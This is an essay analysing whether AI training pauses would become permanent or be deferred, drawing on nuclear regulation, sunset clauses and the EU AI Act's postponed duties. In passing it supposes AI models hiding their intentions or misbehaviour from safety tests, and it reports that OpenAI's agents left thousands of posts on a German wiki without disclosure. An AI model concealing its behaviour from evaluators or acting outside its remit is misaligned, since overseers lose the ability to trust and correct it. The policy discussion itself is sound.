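The economist Robert Higgs made the best-known argument for fearing that measures will become permanent. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the world wars, the Great Depression and other crises wore down the traditional limits on the US federal government, whose powers shrank somewhat after each crisis but not to their previous level. His later paper *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* explains that people inside and outside government contribute to this growth by using crises to pass measures they already wanted. Higgs has also quoted the sociologist William Graham Sumner's remark that a society can't "just drop the experiment whenever we choose".

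More recent evidence is harder to interpret. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste* finds that COVID-19 regulations grew by 0.41% from 2019 to 2020 and by 0.72% over the following year. Rules accumulated during the emergency, but a ratchet would require them to remain after it ended.

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that lets government powers grow but keeps them from shrinking. People who agree to emergency powers can foresee that they might last. Even when a ratchet exists, the old arrangement may have been worth replacing. This is a good objection to treating the ratchet as a general law of history, but it leaves open whether such a mechanism exists for AI.

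American nuclear power is the usual example of safety rules that only get stricter. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, points out that although building new plants is legal, capacity has been essentially flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules without an obvious limit. Critics often blame the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", because regulators can require more protection from a plant that becomes cheaper to run.

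Defenders of the regulator point to other causes. Utilities cancelled dozens of orders in the 1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The regulator has also been limited since the 1980s by its own backfitting rule, which requires it to show that most new demands on existing plants would substantially improve safety and justify the expense. Strict rules probably made plants more expensive, but it is hard to say how much of the stagnation they caused.

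### How an AI pause could get stuck

Barnett thinks there is a 10–50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI in a way that delays it by more than ten years and has no fixed end. A government might intend the restriction to be permanent, extend a temporary one, or impose rules too strict to meet. He suggests two mechanisms that would make a pause hard to end:

- Nobody can strictly prove that a model is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. If proof is the release condition, developers might not meet it for decades.
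- Computing power and algorithms keep improving during the pause. Capabilities could then jump when it ends, which gives officials a reason to extend it, and the longer they wait, the larger the possible jump.

Barnett's historical examples are mixed. Scientists lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research within a few years, and the US government lifted its 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Both ended once officials had written rules for doing the work, so they had something like a release condition. Barnett's main example of a temporary measure that stuck is Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, which became a complete phase-out. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had only relaxed it in 2010. He also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, but that moratorium had collapsed in 1961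 when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

In the running example, a mistaken pause loses 10. Suppose a mistaken pause that gets stuck loses 100, and the benefit of pausing when alignment is hard remains 20. The table shows how the value of the trigger changes with the chance of getting stuck.

| Chance that a mistaken pause gets stuck | Average loss in the easy world | Probability of the hard world at which a pause pays | Value, middle cut-off | Value, strict cut-off |
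|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 33% | 3.4 | 2.65 |
| 10% | 19 | 49% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 55 | 73% | -2.9 | 1.1 |

The middle cut-off does more harm than good once the chance passes about 27%, while the strict one is still worthwhile up to about 84%. Someone who fears a ratchet should therefore want stronger evidence before a pause than someone who fears deferral usually does.

The campaign group PauseAI takes the worry about endless deferral seriously. Its *Mitigating pause failures* proposes stating in advance when development should resume. But PauseAI's own condition is a good enough consensus that people know how to develop aligned AI, however powerful, and can do so carefully and democratically. The retroactive argument similarly requires safety researchers to agree. Because experts haven't converged on how hard alignment is, either condition could keep a pause going for a very long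 time, even if alignment is easy.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation that made its author, who had supported a pause, more wary of one. The other participant, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, expects a ban on training new systems to last no more than three or four years before somebody defects. AI is useful even in secret, whereas a country gets little use from a nuclear weapon until others know about it. Antra also expects regulation to push research into black markets, and thinks that humans who treated AI systems as adversaries might make them behave like adversaries.

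Antra also thinks that politics would make it virtually impossible to end a pause. This is compatible with the prediction that a pause would soon collapse. It could remain law for companies that obey it while others train in secret, leaving the careful developers stuck. These claims are guesses from an informal conversation, and the post's author still thinks a slowdown could work if people designed it well in advance. If antra is right about defection, being able to verify a pause matters more than its expiry date.

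### What has happened so far

| Measure | What happened | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses in 2026 | Ended within weeks | The companies |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Loosened in February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Introduced provisionally in May 2025 and still in force | Anthropic |
| The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls | Lasted several weeks | The US government |
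| EU duties for high-risk AI | Postponed by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for AI built into products | EU legislators |

The EU case shows how a trigger can disappear. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into products a year later. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the rules once it confirmed that the standards or other tools were ready. Stand-alone systems would then have had six months to comply, until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and AI built into products 12 months, until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

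SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link to the standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates. Civil society groups opposed reopening the law at all. Legislators dropped the trigger and kept only the final dates, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. It announced the adoption on 29 June, less than five weeks before the first original deadline. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready.

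The delay supports the fear of deferral, but it also counts against the idea that direct regulation would avoid deferral. The postponed rules mostly concern everyday uses of AI, not loss of control over advanced systems. The same law also tightened some rules by banning AI tools that create fake nude images of real people.

The measures that imposed large losses on companies ended quickly or weakened, while the fairly cheap one lasted. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a small ratchet, because the company introduced them as a precaution and has since promised to keep them. The overall pattern fits Posner and Vermeule's view that emergency measures do not inevitably become permanent. It also suggests that deferral is the bigger danger for pauses that companies control.

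But companies had strong reasons to end their own pauses, so these cases are a weak test of the ratchet. Barnett fears measures run by officials who lose little by keeping them. The suspension of Anthropic's models shows that a government restriction can be short, but it applied to finished products. New York's permit pause is closer to what he fears, because the companies it hurts can't lift it. No government has yet stopped the training of advanced models and then had to decide whether to let it resume.

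The record also can't show what companies would do if evidence that alignment is hard became much stronger. They paused after incidents they could fix, and restarted once they had fixed them.

### Expiry dates

The most obvious protection against a ratchet is a sunset clause, under which a law or public body expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. US states have used such clauses widely since the 1970s. They can make a measure easier to pass, because opponents expect it to end. They can also fail, either because legislators make a temporary measure permanent or because they let a useful one lapse. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, after ten years.

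Research doesn't show that sunset clauses reliably lead to repeal. In an abstract posted by Election Law Blog, Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, who carried out one of the larger studies of temporary laws, describes a "dearth" of evidence about how legislators use them. Tax law has many examples of renewal. According to *Lasting Legislation*, more than a hundred American tax provisions had expiry dates at the start of this century, and at the end of 2010 Congress renewed some of the most important, including lower rates on dividends and capital gains.

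Most of the recent evidence concerns economic growth. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* summarises a study by the institute's own researcher, Ryan Quandt, which compared US states from 1963 to 2022. Automatic expiry for agencies was associated with an increase of 27–60% in a state's output per person over time. That is implausibly large for a change in how legislatures review agencies, so something else probably explains much of it. The study's findings on design are more believable. Tennessee, where administrative rules expire within a year unless legislators renew them, did best among the states with expiry dates for rules, while New Hampshire's and Utah's results were inconclusive. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which covers the same research, concludes that without a credible threat of expiry and a thorough review, the dates become "symbolic deadlines".

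The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* describes sunset reviews as mainly a way for legislatures to keep agencies in line and stop them from getting too close to the governor. An AI regulator facing renewal every six months might therefore spend a lot of effort pleasing legislators, and companies would know when to lobby.

Suppose a pause has a 50% chance of getting stuck in the easy world, so a trigger set at the middle cut-off is worth -2.9. An expiry date lowers that chance to 10%, but in a fifth of hard worlds legislators let the pause end too soon, which halves its benefit there. The trigger is then worth +1.7. If legislators instead renew mistaken pauses out of habit and still let a fifth of the useful ones end too soon, the chance of getting stuck stays at 50% and the trigger is worth -3.4, slightly worse than with no expiry date.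 An expiry date therefore helps only if legislators' decisions follow the evidence.

### Reviews, burdens of proof and outside judges

A scheduled review is weaker than an expiry date, because nothing changes if officials don't hold it. It suits safeguards that should continue by default. For a pause, it could require officials to publish what they have learned and whether the condition for ending the pause is still achievable. The obvious failure is that officials conclude "not yet" at every review, which could be a ratchet if the measure is already in force and a deferral if it isn't.

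The burden of proof could also shift over time. A regulator might impose a three-month pause because it can't rule out a serious danger, but need positive evidence of danger to extend it. This would allow a quick response without making it permanent. The approach fails if models hide their misbehaviour. In the earlier example, where this happens in half of hard worlds, tests that find nothing can lower the probability of a hard world only to about 18%. A company that has to show the probability is under 5% would fail, and so would a regulator that has to show it is above 1/3. Shifting the burden on a fixed date would therefore end the pause without any new evidence.

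An outside evaluator can stop a company from changing the conditions under which it must pause. In one version of the scheme proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests the models of several AI developers. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and the others pause related work, so that none gains a lead. They resume only when they meet safety thresholds.

The scheme reduces the pressure to defer, but it also lets one company's false alarm stop all the others. If five companies each run the middle test once in the easy world, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one sets off a pause is 67%. With the strict cut-off it is 23%. The auditor should therefore use a strict cut-off or confirm a result before telling everyone to stop. The auditor's independence also matters, because one that relies on the companies for its income might hesitate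 to fail a model. An auditor blamed only for disasters might also hesitate to let work resume.

A public log of past triggers would help with both fears, and it is the easiest of these measures to adopt. It would record each trigger's original wording and date, the evidence that would meet it, what happened, and how any response ended. A developer that changed a trigger would have to add its reason and how close its models were to meeting it at the time. The log would show how often companies had responded to triggers and how often they had rewritten them, so nobody would have to imagine what people might have promised in 2020.

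The log would be useless if companies chose what went in it. OpenAI didn't disclose that its agents had left thousands of posts on a German wiki until outside researchers reported it. A company could also write triggers so vague that none ever clearly fired. An outside evaluator should keep the log and be able to enter an incident, or a trigger it thinks has fired, even if the company disagrees.
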